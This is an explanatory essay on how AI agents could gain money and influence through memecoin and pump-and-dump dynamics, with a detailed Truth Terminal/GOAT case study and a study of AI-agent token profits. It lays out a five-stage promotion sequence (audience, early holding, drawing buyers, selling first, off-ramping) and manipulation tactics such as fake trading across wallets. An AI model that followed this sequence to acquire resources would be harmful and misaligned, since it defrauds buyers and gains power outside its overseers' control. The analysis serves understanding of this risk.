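# How AI agents could gain money and influence by moving attention-driven markets

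## How attention moves a price, and how a promoter turns that into cash

In an attention-driven market, an asset's price depends mainly on how many people notice it and very little on any income it yields. Memecoins are the purest example. These crypto tokens give holders no claim on income, and people buy them because of a joke, a story or a personality. Some listed stocks behave this way for a while, as GameStop did in January 2021 when small investors crowded into it.

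Promoters have long made money from attention-driven markets. In a pump-and-dump, someone buys an asset, promotes it deceptively to raise its price, and sells to the people the promotion drew in. Most of the work is writing posts, keeping an audience and placing trades, and software can now do all of that. An AI agent is a program built on a language model or another learned model that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or trading, towards a goal. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent that could raise a price and sell during the rise could gain resources that nobody gave it. Its profit would depend on the same arithmetic as a human promoter's, and would be much smaller than the price charts suggest.

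### Why people buy an asset that pays nothing

A share of stock normally entitles its holder to vote and to receive part of any dividends, but a memecoin gives its holder neither right. The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which produce no yield and carry no right to a business's future income, profits or assets.

That matters because economists usually value an asset by its income. They call the present value of its future dividends its fundamental value, and the most widely accepted definition of a bubble, according to *Rational Bubbles* (2024), is a price above that value. Traders can estimate a stock's fundamental value, though with uncertainty. Those who trust their estimate buy when the price falls far below it and sell when the price climbs far above it, and their trades pull the price back. For a memecoin, the fundamental value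 is zero. *Cryptocurrency Equilibria Through Game Theoretic Optimization* (2018) says that cryptocurrencies in general have zero expected dividends, book value and replacement value. So traders can't judge from the token itself whether one cent is cheap or four cents is expensive.

Buying can still be rational if there is a good enough chance that someone else will pay more later. Suppose the token will either quadruple before the buyer sells or go to zero. A one-in-four chance of the rise is enough to break even on average, so anyone who believes the chance is better than that has a reason to buy, whatever they think of the token. *Bitcoin and its impact on the economy* (2020) connects this "greater fool" argument with the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson, who in 1982 described investors who go by past returns and ignore fundamentals. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a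 survey of definitions, points out that a price above fundamental value may fall but need not.

The buyers cannot all make a profit. The token earns no money of its own, so any cash that one person takes out must come from what others put in.

Laboratory markets suggest that once traders stop thinking about value, the price depends heavily on how much cash they have. *Valuation, Liquidity Price, and Stability of Cryptocurrencies* (2018) describes a much-repeated experiment with an asset that pays 24 cents on average in each of 15 periods and then expires. Traders can easily calculate that it is worth 360 cents at the start and 24 cents less after each period, yet prices typically begin below that value and then climb far above it. No bubble formed when cash per share equalled fundamental value, but doubling the cash produced a large one, with a peak price close to total cash divided by the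 number of shares. If people overbid for an asset whose value they can calculate, they have even less to guide them when pricing a memecoin.

Attention is easier to isolate in real tokens, because thousands of them differ in little but their names. *Names without information* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 458,174 tokens from one launchpad (a site where anyone can issue a token), all with the same terms and no cash flows. Within an hour, 34.9% of the tokens with the least appealing names had attracted an outside buyer, compared with 52.8% of those with the most appealing names. When the paper compared tokens from the same creator and allowed for the money that arrived in the first hour, that early money made a meaningful difference to how high a token's total value went, but the name did not. Names seem to work as meeting points for buyers, though the same name drew less money each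 time someone reused it.

The result suggests that a catchy joke is not enough. Among launches by the same creator, a better name had only a tiny effect on whether a launch attracted a buyer, and the effect did not replicate in the half of the data that the researchers had held back. Most of the gap was between creators. The data do not cover promotion, so they cannot show why some creators were more successful, but an existing audience is an obvious possible explanation.

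### One pool, one promoter and $100,000 from newcomers

Most new memecoins trade against a liquidity pool, a shared stock of two assets held by a program. Anyone can trade with the pool at a price set by a formula, so a buyer does not need to find a seller. The usual formula is the constant-product rule. If the pool holds *x* dollars and *y* tokens, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, and the price of a token is *x* / *y*. This example uses dollars and ignores fees, but real pools generally hold a cryptocurrency instead of dollars and charge a fee (0.3% on Uniswap V2, a large exchange of this type).

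A pool holds $100,000 and 10 million tokens. The product of the two numbers is one trillion, and the price is one cent per token. A promoter owns another 2 million tokens outside the pool. The promotion draws in newcomers, who buy $100,000 worth of tokens from the pool. The pool now has $200,000, so its tokens must fall to 5 million to keep the product at one trillion. The newcomers have received the other 5 million at an average of two cents each, and the price is now four cents. The promoter then sells, followed by the newcomers.

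| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | 10 million | $0.0100 |
| Newcomers spend $100,000 | $200,000 | 5 million | $0.0400 |
| Promoter sells 2 million tokens | $142,857 | 7 million | $0.0204 |
| Newcomers sell 5 million tokens | $83,333 | 12 million | $0.0069 |

The price quadrupled when the dollars doubled because, with the product fixed, the price is proportional to the square of the dollar reserve. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives a smaller example of this, in which a deposit equal to 10% of the reserve raises the price by 21%.

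At four cents, the promoter's 2 million tokens are worth $80,000. This is the paper gain, the value of a holding at the last quoted price. The realised gain, the money the promoter receives from selling, is about $57,100, because each token sold lowers the price of the next. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) gives the general formula. Selling *q* tokens into a pool that holds *x* dollars and *y* tokens brings in *xq* / (*y* + *q*), so the paper value is 1 + *q*/*y* times the proceeds. Here that factor is 1 + 2/5, or 1.4.

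Without the newcomers, the same 2 million tokens would have sold for about $16,700, and that money would have come from whoever funded the pool. The promotion earned the promoter about $40,500 more. If the newcomers sell next, they get back about $59,500 of the $100,000 they spent. Their $40,500 loss exactly equals the promoter's extra gain. If the newcomers had sold first, they would have recovered the full $100,000 and the promoter would have received $16,700. Newcomers who hold on may still avoid the loss if another wave of buyers arrives and takes it on instead.

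A sincere enthusiast who owned 2 million tokens, praised them in public and then sold them would receive the same $57,100. The episode is a pump-and-dump only if the promoter deceives buyers, and trading records alone can't show that. In *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) calls a scheme "pump-and-dump-like" only if a group of wallets acts together, the price rises and falls quickly, and the group takes out more money than it put in. The criteria leave out intent because a blockchain does not record it.

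The pool's depth matters as much as the size of the crowd, so a small audience can move the price more in a thin market. If the pool were ten times deeper, with $1 million and 100 million tokens, the same newcomers spending the same $100,000 would raise the price by 21%. The promoter's 2 million tokens would then sell for about $23,700, only $4,100 more than they would have without promotion.

They also offer the least money to take. Suppose the promoter in the original pool example holds 50 million tokens. After the newcomers have bought, the price is four cents again and the holding is worth $2 million on paper. Selling it all brings in only about $182,000, because the pool contains $200,000 and no seller can take out more than that. If the newcomers sell afterwards, they get about $1,500 between them.

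Market capitalisation, the price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, shows almost nothing about how much money the promoter could take out. That depends on the cash in the pool, how many tokens the promoter holds, and who sells first. In the version with 50 million tokens, the newcomers' $100,000 raises market capitalisation from $600,000 to $2.4 million, and newspapers and tracking sites would report the larger figure.

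The gap between quoted and extractable value is just as wide in practice. *A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) examined 17,194 tokens that appeared on Uniswap V2 in late 2024 and simulated a simple trading bot that bought each token early, if the token lasted long enough, and sold after its price rose. The simulated bot made a profit of 2,180 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) on a stake of 140 ETH. All but 16 ETH came from tokens that security services had flagged as honeypots, which buyers cannot sell. The other 16 ETH depended on price spikes so brief that an outside trader could hardly have caught them.

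In one case Naviglio and colleagues describe, a token's owner withdrew nearly all the money from the pool (a "rug pull"). Somebody then spent about 0.05 ETH on what was left, and the quoted price of one token jumped from roughly five trillionths of an ETH to 426 ETH, even though the pool held only 0.05 ETH. Across the whole sample, the most extreme valuations occurred mostly in nearly empty pools.

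### Starting from an empty pool

Somebody has to stock an ordinary pool before trading can begin. A bonding curve, a formula that raises a new token's price as people buy more of it, lets the token trade as soon as it is created, without anyone putting up money first. Pump.fun, the largest memecoin launchpad on the Solana blockchain, popularized the method after it opened in January 2024. Its users had created over 3 million tokens by that November, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025).

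The curve applies the constant-product rule to a reserve that is partly imaginary. In the version Gafarov models, the reserve starts as if it held 30 SOL (Solana's currency) and a billion tokens, though no one has deposited any SOL. If the first buyers spend 30 SOL, the SOL counted in the reserve doubles to 60, the number of tokens in it halves and the price quadruples, as in the example above. Sellers can take out only the 30 SOL that buyers paid in. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) explains that once the real SOL in the reserve reaches a fixed threshold, the token "graduates" to an ordinary liquidity pool.

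Creating a token costs a promoter almost nothing. The median cost was about ten cents for the tokens that Cao and colleagues studied, which traded on a similar curve on another blockchain. Buying early is a large advantage, because everyone who buys later pays a higher price and supplies the cash that earlier holders take out. In the same data, the last buyers of a token earned returns about 36 percentage points lower than the first buyers did.

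Tokens are also cheap and easy to launch, so many compete for attention and few get much of it. Pump.fun users launched 200,443 tokens in 88 hours of September 2026, according to Gafarov's study of early-buyer groups. Among launches with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL and only 2.4% reached 60 SOL.

Gafarov's simulation of a team exit supports the same conclusion. A team launches a token, buys early through 30 wallets, trades while outsiders arrive, and then sells everything before they do. Over 10,000 runs, the team gained 29.6 SOL on average and the outsiders lost 39.8. The difference went to fees or was left stranded in the curve. The team profited in every run, but the model lets it sell first, so that result is close to an assumption. Varying the settings was more informative, and showed that the team's gain depended mainly on how much attention its tokens attracted,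 on fees and on its own trading. Frequent trading among its own wallets was expensive, and such fake activity is profitable only if it brings in outsiders' money. A team of 20 wallets made 33.4 SOL, while one of 110 wallets made 2.2.

Real groups have had less consistent results. In most periods, the groups that Gafarov identified on Pump.fun took in more SOL than they spent. In a few they took in less, but some of those negative results became positive when a group was defined differently. These figures don't measure profit, because they leave out tokens received by transfer and costs paid elsewhere.

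Cao and colleagues estimated traders' gains and losses across about 210,000 tokens. Among outside buyers, those who lost money lost $143.9 million in total, and those who made money gained $136.2 million. Creators gained $7.0 million net on their own positions, or roughly $33 a token. Most of the money therefore moved from slower buyers to quicker ones rather than to creators. The creators' share is probably too low, because a creator's secret second wallet counts as an outsider unless its trading reveals the connection. The totals also value unsold tokens at their last price, so some of the gains exist only on paper.

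### What is different about a listed stock

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Every sale needs a willing buyer, whereas a pool must always buy. A promoter who sells a large block fills the highest offers first and then lower ones, so there is a gap between paper and realised gains here too. Gafarov notes that anyone trading on a curve can calculate the exact effect of their own trade in advance. On an exchange, the gap is harder to predict because other traders can add or cancel offers at any moment.

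Stock exchanges can also halt trading when a price moves too sharply, which gives buyers time to think and regulators time to look into it. A typical pool trades around the clock without such halts. Stockbrokers must know who their customers are, while a person or a program can open a crypto wallet without giving a name. Companies also have earnings, so when a stock's price rises far above what those earnings justify, some traders will bet that it will fall.

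The law also differs, because a memecoin is not in itself a security under the SEC's 2026 interpretation, although someone can sell one as part of an investment contract, which is a security. Fraud is still illegal. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, which the 2026 text replaced, warned in February 2025 that promoters who defraud buyers could face prosecution under other federal and state laws.

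### Five stages between an audience and a purchase

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manipulator exploits people who automatically copy the trades of successful wallets. The manipulator shows off a wallet with a winning record, buys a new token at or just after launch, spreads the holding across several wallets, fakes trading and enthusiastic comments, and sells to the copiers. The paper treats this as almost a zero-sum game. The sequence has five stages if we leave out the details specific to copy trading and add spending the proceeds at the end.

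1. Gain an audience. People must be paying attention to the promoter, or to something the promoter can speak through, before a promotion can work at all.
2. Hold the asset early. The promoter can buy at launch, create the token, or receive it as a gift from someone who hopes for publicity. A promoter who holds nothing may make other people rich and get nothing for it.
3. Draw buyers. Views and likes do not move the pool; only purchases do. The evidence to look for is new money that arrived because of the promotion and would not have come anyway.
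4. Sell. The promoter has to get out before the newcomers, into a pool with enough cash in it. Until then there is only a paper gain.
5. Spend the proceeds. Some suppliers take crypto directly. Otherwise the money must pass through an off-ramp, a point where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money, goods or services, often with an identity check.

An AI agent might manage some of these stages and not others. It can post if it has a social media account, but selling requires the private key that signs a wallet's transactions, and a human may well hold that key. An agent's operational autonomy is the degree to which the agent, rather than a person, starts, approves and signs an action, and it can be high at one stage and zero at the next. In 2024, a chatbot's posts helped draw buyers to the GOAT token, but somebody else had created the token.

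## Truth Terminal: a chatbot, a shock meme and the GOAT token

The chatbot Truth Terminal was a language model with an account on X (formerly Twitter). *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the crypto-wallet tracking company Arkham, said it might be on its way to becoming the first AI millionaire. It is the best-known case of an AI system coming into money through a memecoin. But the money depended on the actions of a great many people, and the word "millionaire" leaves out most of them.

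### A joke religion and a $50,000 grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, started with an experiment called Infinite Backrooms. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, he had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other about the meaning of existence in an endless loop. The chatbot was Claude 3 Opus, from the AI company Anthropic. The conversation produced the "Gospel of Goatse", a mock religion based on goatse, an obscene picture that people in the late 1990s tricked one another into opening.

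Ayrey wrote a joke research paper about the idea and then trained another model, Truth Terminal, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's freely available Llama. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces his summary, in which two AIs talking to each other produced a "maladaptive meme virus" and his paper carried it into the new model. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the training data at just 500 megabytes. The bot's fixation on goatse therefore came, at least in part, from text that Ayrey wrote or chose.

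The X account became active in mid-June 2024. Ayrey approved its posts and decided whom it interacted with, according to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, which calls the bot semi-autonomous. He told Agnew that he selects among branches of possible text, generates continuations and steers towards whatever is new. So the model wrote the posts, but Ayrey's preference for novelty influenced what the audience saw.

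In July Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked the bot about its goals and its need for money. After some discussion he agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin, and the account posted a wallet address for the payment. The Information says the gift was apparently meant to help fund Ayrey's project. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit the money with sparking the bot's ambition to launch a token.

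Andreessen's posts about Truth Terminal probably helped it more than the bitcoin he sent. It had only a few dozen followers before he found it, and much of its early audience came through his endorsement. Few bots get that kind of support from a famous investor.

### A stranger creates the token

An anonymous Pump.fun user named @EZX7c1, not the bot, created the token Goatseus Maximus (ticker GOAT), according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* lists the token's lowest price as about two thousandths of a cent, on its launch day, 10 October 2024. Andreessen has denied owning any GOAT or having any connection to it.

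According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the bot's posts inspired the token's anonymous creator, and the bot's account endorsed the token soon after it appeared. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the endorsement. Even so, if he was still approving the bot's posts in October, as he had in the summer, he let the endorsement through. Other people could also prompt the bot by writing to it on X, and crypto promoters were soon doing so in large numbers. Ayrey called the episode a lesson in "the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation", which is hard to reconcile with his account of choosing what the bot posted.

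The token's market value then rose to just under $300 million within about a week, over $500 million after ten days and over $800 million within two weeks. GOAT became the first Pump.fun token to pass $1 billion, according to Gemini's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Price*. Its price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, which made the almost exactly one billion tokens in existence worth about $1.36 billion.

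The bot's posts probably contributed to the rise, since the price rose after the endorsement and buyers were clearly passing the bot's story around. But the same few days also brought press coverage and a billionaire's involvement, and a rising price itself attracts attention to any memecoin. These effects can't be separated using one endorsement of one token. That would require comparing tokens the account praised with similar ones it ignored.

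### Three hundred tokens nobody asked for

The bot also acquired some GOAT, though it never bought any. A user on X prompted it to set up a Solana wallet, and the account replied with an address. Arkham concedes that the bot relied on human intermediaries to create the wallet. Crypto traders then sent the address 1.93 million GOAT, or about 0.2% of the supply.

The senders had a commercial reason, though some may also have been amused. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone can see what a wallet on a public blockchain contains, so sending the bot a new token was cheap advertising. A creator who gave away part of the supply and kept the rest would profit if the bot's account then mentioned the token. By late October the wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value.

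Truth Terminal was also given a token called SCOOP. Fans searched the transcripts of the original Claude conversations and found a passage in which a speaker named Tim outlined a memecoin and asked to hold half the supply. Somebody created the token and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal's wallet. Blockworks reports that these tokens were worth over $7 million on paper in the morning and $4.4 million later that day.

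SCOOP is good evidence that Truth Terminal had influence, but poor evidence that it could persuade people, because it had not asked anyone for the token. People read an old log, treated a line of fiction as an instruction, and carried it out because others were watching the same story and might buy. Fartcoin, a more successful memecoin, has a similar origin. Its concept came out of conversations involving the bot, according to The Grid's directory entry *Truth Terminal*, and the wallet also received a large gift of that token.

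### What the audience was worth to thieves

On 28 October 2024, attackers took over Ayrey's X account. They reportedly used a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's login codes. Posing as Ayrey, they promoted a token called Infinite Backrooms (IB), named after his experiment. The token reached a market value of $25 million and then fell 98%, and the attackers made $600,000, according to *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024).

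Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* gives a lower figure of $400,000 in purchases. The two figures conflict, because sellers can't take out more than buyers put in. Protos adds that some people doubted whether Ayrey had lost the account. They based their doubts on earlier exaggerations about the bot rather than on anything known about the hack. Their doubts also concern who sold the tokens, not how much buyers paid.

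A few posts under the right name raised between $400,000 and $600,000 from buyers who could easily have seen that the token was new. Either sum is a rough market price for a trusted audience. It is only about 2% of the token's peak market value, but buyers had actually paid it, whereas the tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet were valued at a quoted price. The attackers took over an existing following and story, then drew buyers and sold, the two stages of a promotion that the bot could not complete by itself.

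The stolen account belonged to Ayrey, not to the bot, so buyers were trusting the human who spoke for the project. The hack does not show how much they would have paid on the bot's word alone, though the rise of GOAT suggests it would not have been a small amount.

### The gifts become money

Blockworks noted in late October 2024 that the bot could not sign transactions, so any sale would need a human. Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without damaging the market and accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the Fartcoin, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The sale went through around midday on 21 January 2025. It was "over the counter", meaning that the two sides agreed terms privately instead of trading in a public pool. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells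 its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly".

The sale covered 15 million tokens, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025) values it at $25 million, or about $1.67 a token. That is probably the tokens' market value rather than the cash received, since buyers of large private blocks often get a discount and none of these reports gives the price paid. The buyer must still have paid a substantial sum. Selling privately also meant the project didn't have to sell 15 million tokens through a pool, though the news alone cut Fartcoin's price by 13% within a day.

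Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT. Around the same time, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT, and many observers suspected a link to the project. The project's reported holdings support this suspicion. It held 1.93 million GOAT in October, and adding 3.07 million gives 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva reports it held in January.

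Ayrey also set up a foundation to own the wallets and the intellectual property, with a council of humans to act for the bot. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that he called this a short-term solution, a kind of guardianship or conservatorship, in which others manage the affairs of someone who cannot manage their own. The ultimate aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Tax was another motive, as lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to the project without leaving Ayrey to pay tax on unrealized gains.

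According to Ayrey, the foundation could now afford to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. This is the closest the case comes to an AI system gaining computing power through attention, but the gain was the ability to buy it, and humans controlled the spending.

### Half a million, forty million or $17,485

Published figures for Truth Terminal's wealth differ by a factor of more than two thousand, mostly because they refer to different dates and wallets.

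| Date | Figure | What it counts | Paper or realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | $500,000 to $656,000 | One Solana wallet, nearly all of it 1.93 million gifted GOAT | Paper |
| Later in October 2024 | Over $1 million | The gifted GOAT at a higher price | Paper |
| January 2025 | $43 million | More than 500 tokens in a new treasury | Paper |
| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | Assets under management, with no wallet address given | Unclear |

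The first two rows describe the same tokens. Arkham valued the GOAT at about $635,000 when each token was worth roughly 33 cents. The holding passed $1 million around ten days after launch, when the price passed 52 cents and GOAT's market value reached about $520 million. At the November peak, those tokens would have been worth $2.6 million. The increase in value didn't require the bot or anyone near it to make a trade. The figures also seem to leave out Andreessen's $50,000, which was in bitcoin and therefore on another blockchain.

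More than $25 million of the roughly $40 million was the quoted value of a single gifted token, BORI. Another $7.4 million was leftover Fartcoin, and the GOAT stake was worth about $1.6 million at that week's price. Vasileva writes that nobody could readily sell such gifts without more or less destroying the projects behind them. It is unclear whether the $43 million includes cash from the Fartcoin sale.

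The $17,485 in the last row is harder to explain. It comes from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of the wider market in AI-linked tokens. A collapse in memecoin prices explains much of the fall, but not all of it. At the lowest price CoinGecko records for GOAT, 1.162 cents, the 5 million GOAT of January 2025 would still have been worth about $58,000. Either the foundation had sold or moved most of its GOAT by November, or the study was counting a different wallet. Yu and colleagues found no blockchain address they could use to verify Truth Terminal's trades, so readers can't tell from their table which explanation is right. Yet elsewhere the study includes Truth Terminal in a group of projects chosen because their treasury wallets were publicly known.

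There are also no public figures for what the buyer paid for the Fartcoin or how much the project has since spent. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much money Truth Terminal's fame has brought in. It could be a few million dollars or more than twenty million.

### The project in 2026

GOAT still trades, but CoinGecko put its market value at $14.1 million in 2026, 99% below its peak. If the foundation still held 5 million tokens then, they would have been worth about $71,000.

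Yu and colleagues found that the project's treasury had made an overall loss by the end of February 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean it lost money it had put in. Their method can't tell gifts from purchases, so it treats a donated token as if the treasury had bought it at the price on the day it arrived. If the token then falls in value, the method counts the fall as a loss.

There seems to be no published 2026 balance for the foundation's wallets. The Grid lists the agent as live and still calls it semi-autonomous. Under the plan Ayrey announced in January 2025, a foundation was the owner, a human council was the guardian, and the bot owned nothing. He meant the plan to be temporary, but it is unclear whether he has replaced it.

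### Did an AI talk its way to a fortune?

When the story spread in October 2024, some people read it as an early version of a scenario that worries AI safety researchers. In their view, a model that kept returning to one subject had won over a crowd, who then acted for it and gave it resources. Ayrey encouraged this reading. His summary of events includes the line "misaligned language model persuades human", and he told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

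A sceptic would reply that no bot made the money, and that the episode reveals a lot about crypto but very little about AI. Nobody, including the bot, ever held the hundreds of millions quoted for GOAT. A stranger had created the token, and the bot's own holding came from gifts, not from trading with Andreessen's $50,000. Truth Terminal wrote posts, but it had planned nothing and could not open an account at a crypto exchange. People in an online subculture found it funny and gave it tokens.

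The sceptics are right about nearly everything that happened in October 2024. The claims that an AI launched a memecoin, traded its way to wealth or earned $300 million are false. The bot needed people even for small practical jobs. Ayrey credited it with creating a website for GOAT and helping to register the domain name, but Protos pointed out that the registration depended on Ayrey's login codes and that a human had to fix a fault with the registrar. Before anyone did, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors.

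Whether the model planned any of this is less certain. According to Arkham, the bot had posted repeatedly about launching a token since Andreessen's grant, so the idea did not come wholly from the crowd. But Ayrey had trained the model on a joke about a spreading meme, so it would produce posts about spreading the meme whether or not it had a goal. Ayrey was also choosing among its outputs, and a person who picks the most striking text can make a model look far more single-minded than it is. By January 2025 he also held GOAT himself, which he promised to donate to the project. That doesn't show that he picked posts to raise the price, and he has said that he is "not a crypto person at all", but his stake is another reason not to infer from the account's posts that the model had a goal.

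Events soon undercut the sceptical reply's point about money. Three months later, somebody paid real money for 15 million tokens that the bot had received for nothing. The original $50,000 was real as well. Nobody would have made either payment without the posts, so it is fair to say that text from a language model, with a human editor, attracted resources that its maker had not supplied. The claim that the case has little to do with AI is also too strong. Much of the joke was that the bot was an AI, and a human comedian posting the same lines might not have received a grant from Andreessen or half the supply of SCOOP.

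A weaker claim, that the bot persuaded Ayrey, is still plausible. He is the only person known to have described being persuaded, and he is an artist talking about his own work, but he did act as he described. He found lawyers, recruited a council and set up a legal body whose stated purpose was to give the bot more independence. The crypto traders' behavior needs a different explanation, since most of them had something to gain from the story whether or not they believed it.

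The least supported part of the millionaire story is that the bot controlled the money. Vasileva writes that humans control the wallets of all AI agents and can sell whatever people send to them. Truth Terminal had partial autonomy in posting, but no one has shown that it had any in selling or spending. If Ayrey had closed the X account and kept the wallet keys, the bot could not have stopped him.

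## Who made and lost money on tokens tied to AI agents

Truth Terminal got its token, GOAT, from a stranger. Within weeks of GOAT's launch in October 2024, developers were offering software that let anyone set up an AI agent with a token named after it and a wallet for the proceeds. At their peak in January 2025, tokens of this kind were worth more than $3 billion in total. Yu and colleagues followed 925,323 wallets that held such tokens through the boom and the collapse. A few thousand wallets took most of the gains, and 62% of all the wallets lost money. There is little evidence that AI agents did much of the trading.

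### How an agent gets a token and a wallet

ElizaOS, one of the two toolkits that dominated the market, is open-source software for running agents. A group called ai16z made it popular in late 2024 with its own trading agent, Eliza, which the group funded by issuing a token also called ai16z.

When an ElizaOS agent receives a message, the software adds the wallet's balance, current prices and the earlier conversation to the language model's prompt. The model picks from a list of permitted actions, such as swapping one token for another. The software carries out that action and updates the agent's stored memory. To let an agent trade, a developer has to install trading from a list of more than 90 optional plugins, so some ElizaOS agents cannot trade.

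Virtuals Protocol, on the Base blockchain, does more of the work for the developer. It gives each agent a unique token that serves as both its identity and its wallet. Each agent also has a tradable token, which starts on a bonding curve and later moves to an ordinary liquidity pool, much as on Pump.fun. Buyers need VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, so every popular agent adds to demand for it, even if the agent does nothing useful. Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents there by September 2025.

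Anyone can look up a public wallet's transactions, but a signature looks the same whether a person signed by hand or a program signed on a model's instructions. ElizaOS's code is public, but the plugins and settings of any particular agent generally are not. Yu and colleagues described ten projects in detail. Four had public wallet addresses, and the researchers could not confirm that the AI was trading without human help in any of those four. They suggest that future agents could keep signed logs linking each decision to a trade, or run on hardware that can prove which program signed.

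The people who built the toolkits made modest claims about the agents. ElizaOS's team told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. Virtuals' team said that the successful agents had needed people with trading expertise behind them, and that most agents on the platform were basic connections to outside services. Both teams had commercial reasons to say the opposite, which makes their admissions more believable. In a four-month test that the study cites, most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding large US stocks. These judgments concern the models of 2025, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

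### How the study counted gains and losses

The researchers started with about 1,900 crypto projects that carried an AI label. Many sold infrastructure such as computing power, but 1,035 said they used AI to invest or give investment advice. The researchers chose ten of these to describe, based on size and variety. Only three of the ten traded with pooled money. Two put money into passive schemes that pay a yield, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

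To measure profits, the study used a different but overlapping group of 11 Solana projects whose treasuries (the money and tokens a project manages) were publicly known. The group includes ai16z, Truth Terminal and Zerebro, but no Virtuals agents, because people hold VIRTUAL for too many reasons to link it to any one agent. The losses below therefore leave out a large part of the market.

The study inferred trades from each wallet's balance at the end of each day. It counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale, assuming that the wallet sold its oldest tokens first.

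Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1, buys 100 more at $3, and then sells 150 at $2. It makes $100 on the first 100 tokens and loses $50 on the next 50, for a realised gain of $50. If the price then drops to 50 cents, the remaining 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $25. The wallet then has an unrealised loss of $125 and a total loss of $75.

### A few thousand winners

By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million. Their combined gains had once reached $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion (the study gives both figures), though much of that was only on paper.

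The top 1% of profitable wallets, or 2,590 of the 925,323 wallets in the study, took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. The study's summary calls them "the top 1% of wallets", but the 1% counts only wallets that made a profit. They gained about $700,000 each on average, and the most successful gained $158.2 million on ai16z. The other roughly 256,000 profitable wallets gained about $1,600 each on average.

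If $1.81 billion was 81.4% of the gains, winners gained about $2.2 billion in total. Losers must have lost about $2.4 billion, since the net loss was $191.7 million. Most of the money moved from some holders to others, as it did among the traders on the launchpad that Cao and colleagues studied.

| Token's project | Wallets | Share in profit | Median result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
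| ai16z | 323,320 | 26.1% | −$3.93 | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | 35.8% | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | −$29.69 | about −$165.8 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 4.3% to 27.5% | −$21.05 to $0 | about −$54 million |

Aiccelerate DAO has about 1% of the wallets but accounts for about 86% of the net loss. That is suspicious, because money that buyers lose has to go to someone. Only about 620 Aiccelerate wallets made a profit, and none made more than $28,900, so they gained at most about $18 million in total, while a single wallet lost $56.7 million.

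This is probably because the method counts gifts as purchases, as it did with Truth Terminal's treasury. A founder or backer who received tokens for almost nothing when the price was high would appear to have lost a huge amount. So some of the $191.7 million was probably never cash that anyone spent. The ten groups of holders other than Aiccelerate's lost about $26 million in total.

The figure for the typical holder is more reliable than the total. The median wallet lost money in nine of the 11 projects and broke even in the other two, though in the three largest groups it lost less than $4.

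When people bought mattered more than which agent's token they chose. Most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of one another around the start of 2025 and then fell by 88% to 99%, with an average of 93%. Solana's own currency fell 54% from peak to trough over the study period. If buyers had been judging each agent's trading, the peaks would probably have been more spread out.

The treasuries can't explain the prices either. The ai16z token reached a market value of $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, about 118 times the most its treasury ever held. The token of Axelrod, a Virtuals agent, reached $22.7 million, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. Nearly all the treasuries reached their largest size after the token's price had peaked, so attention to the token seems to have come before the money to manage.

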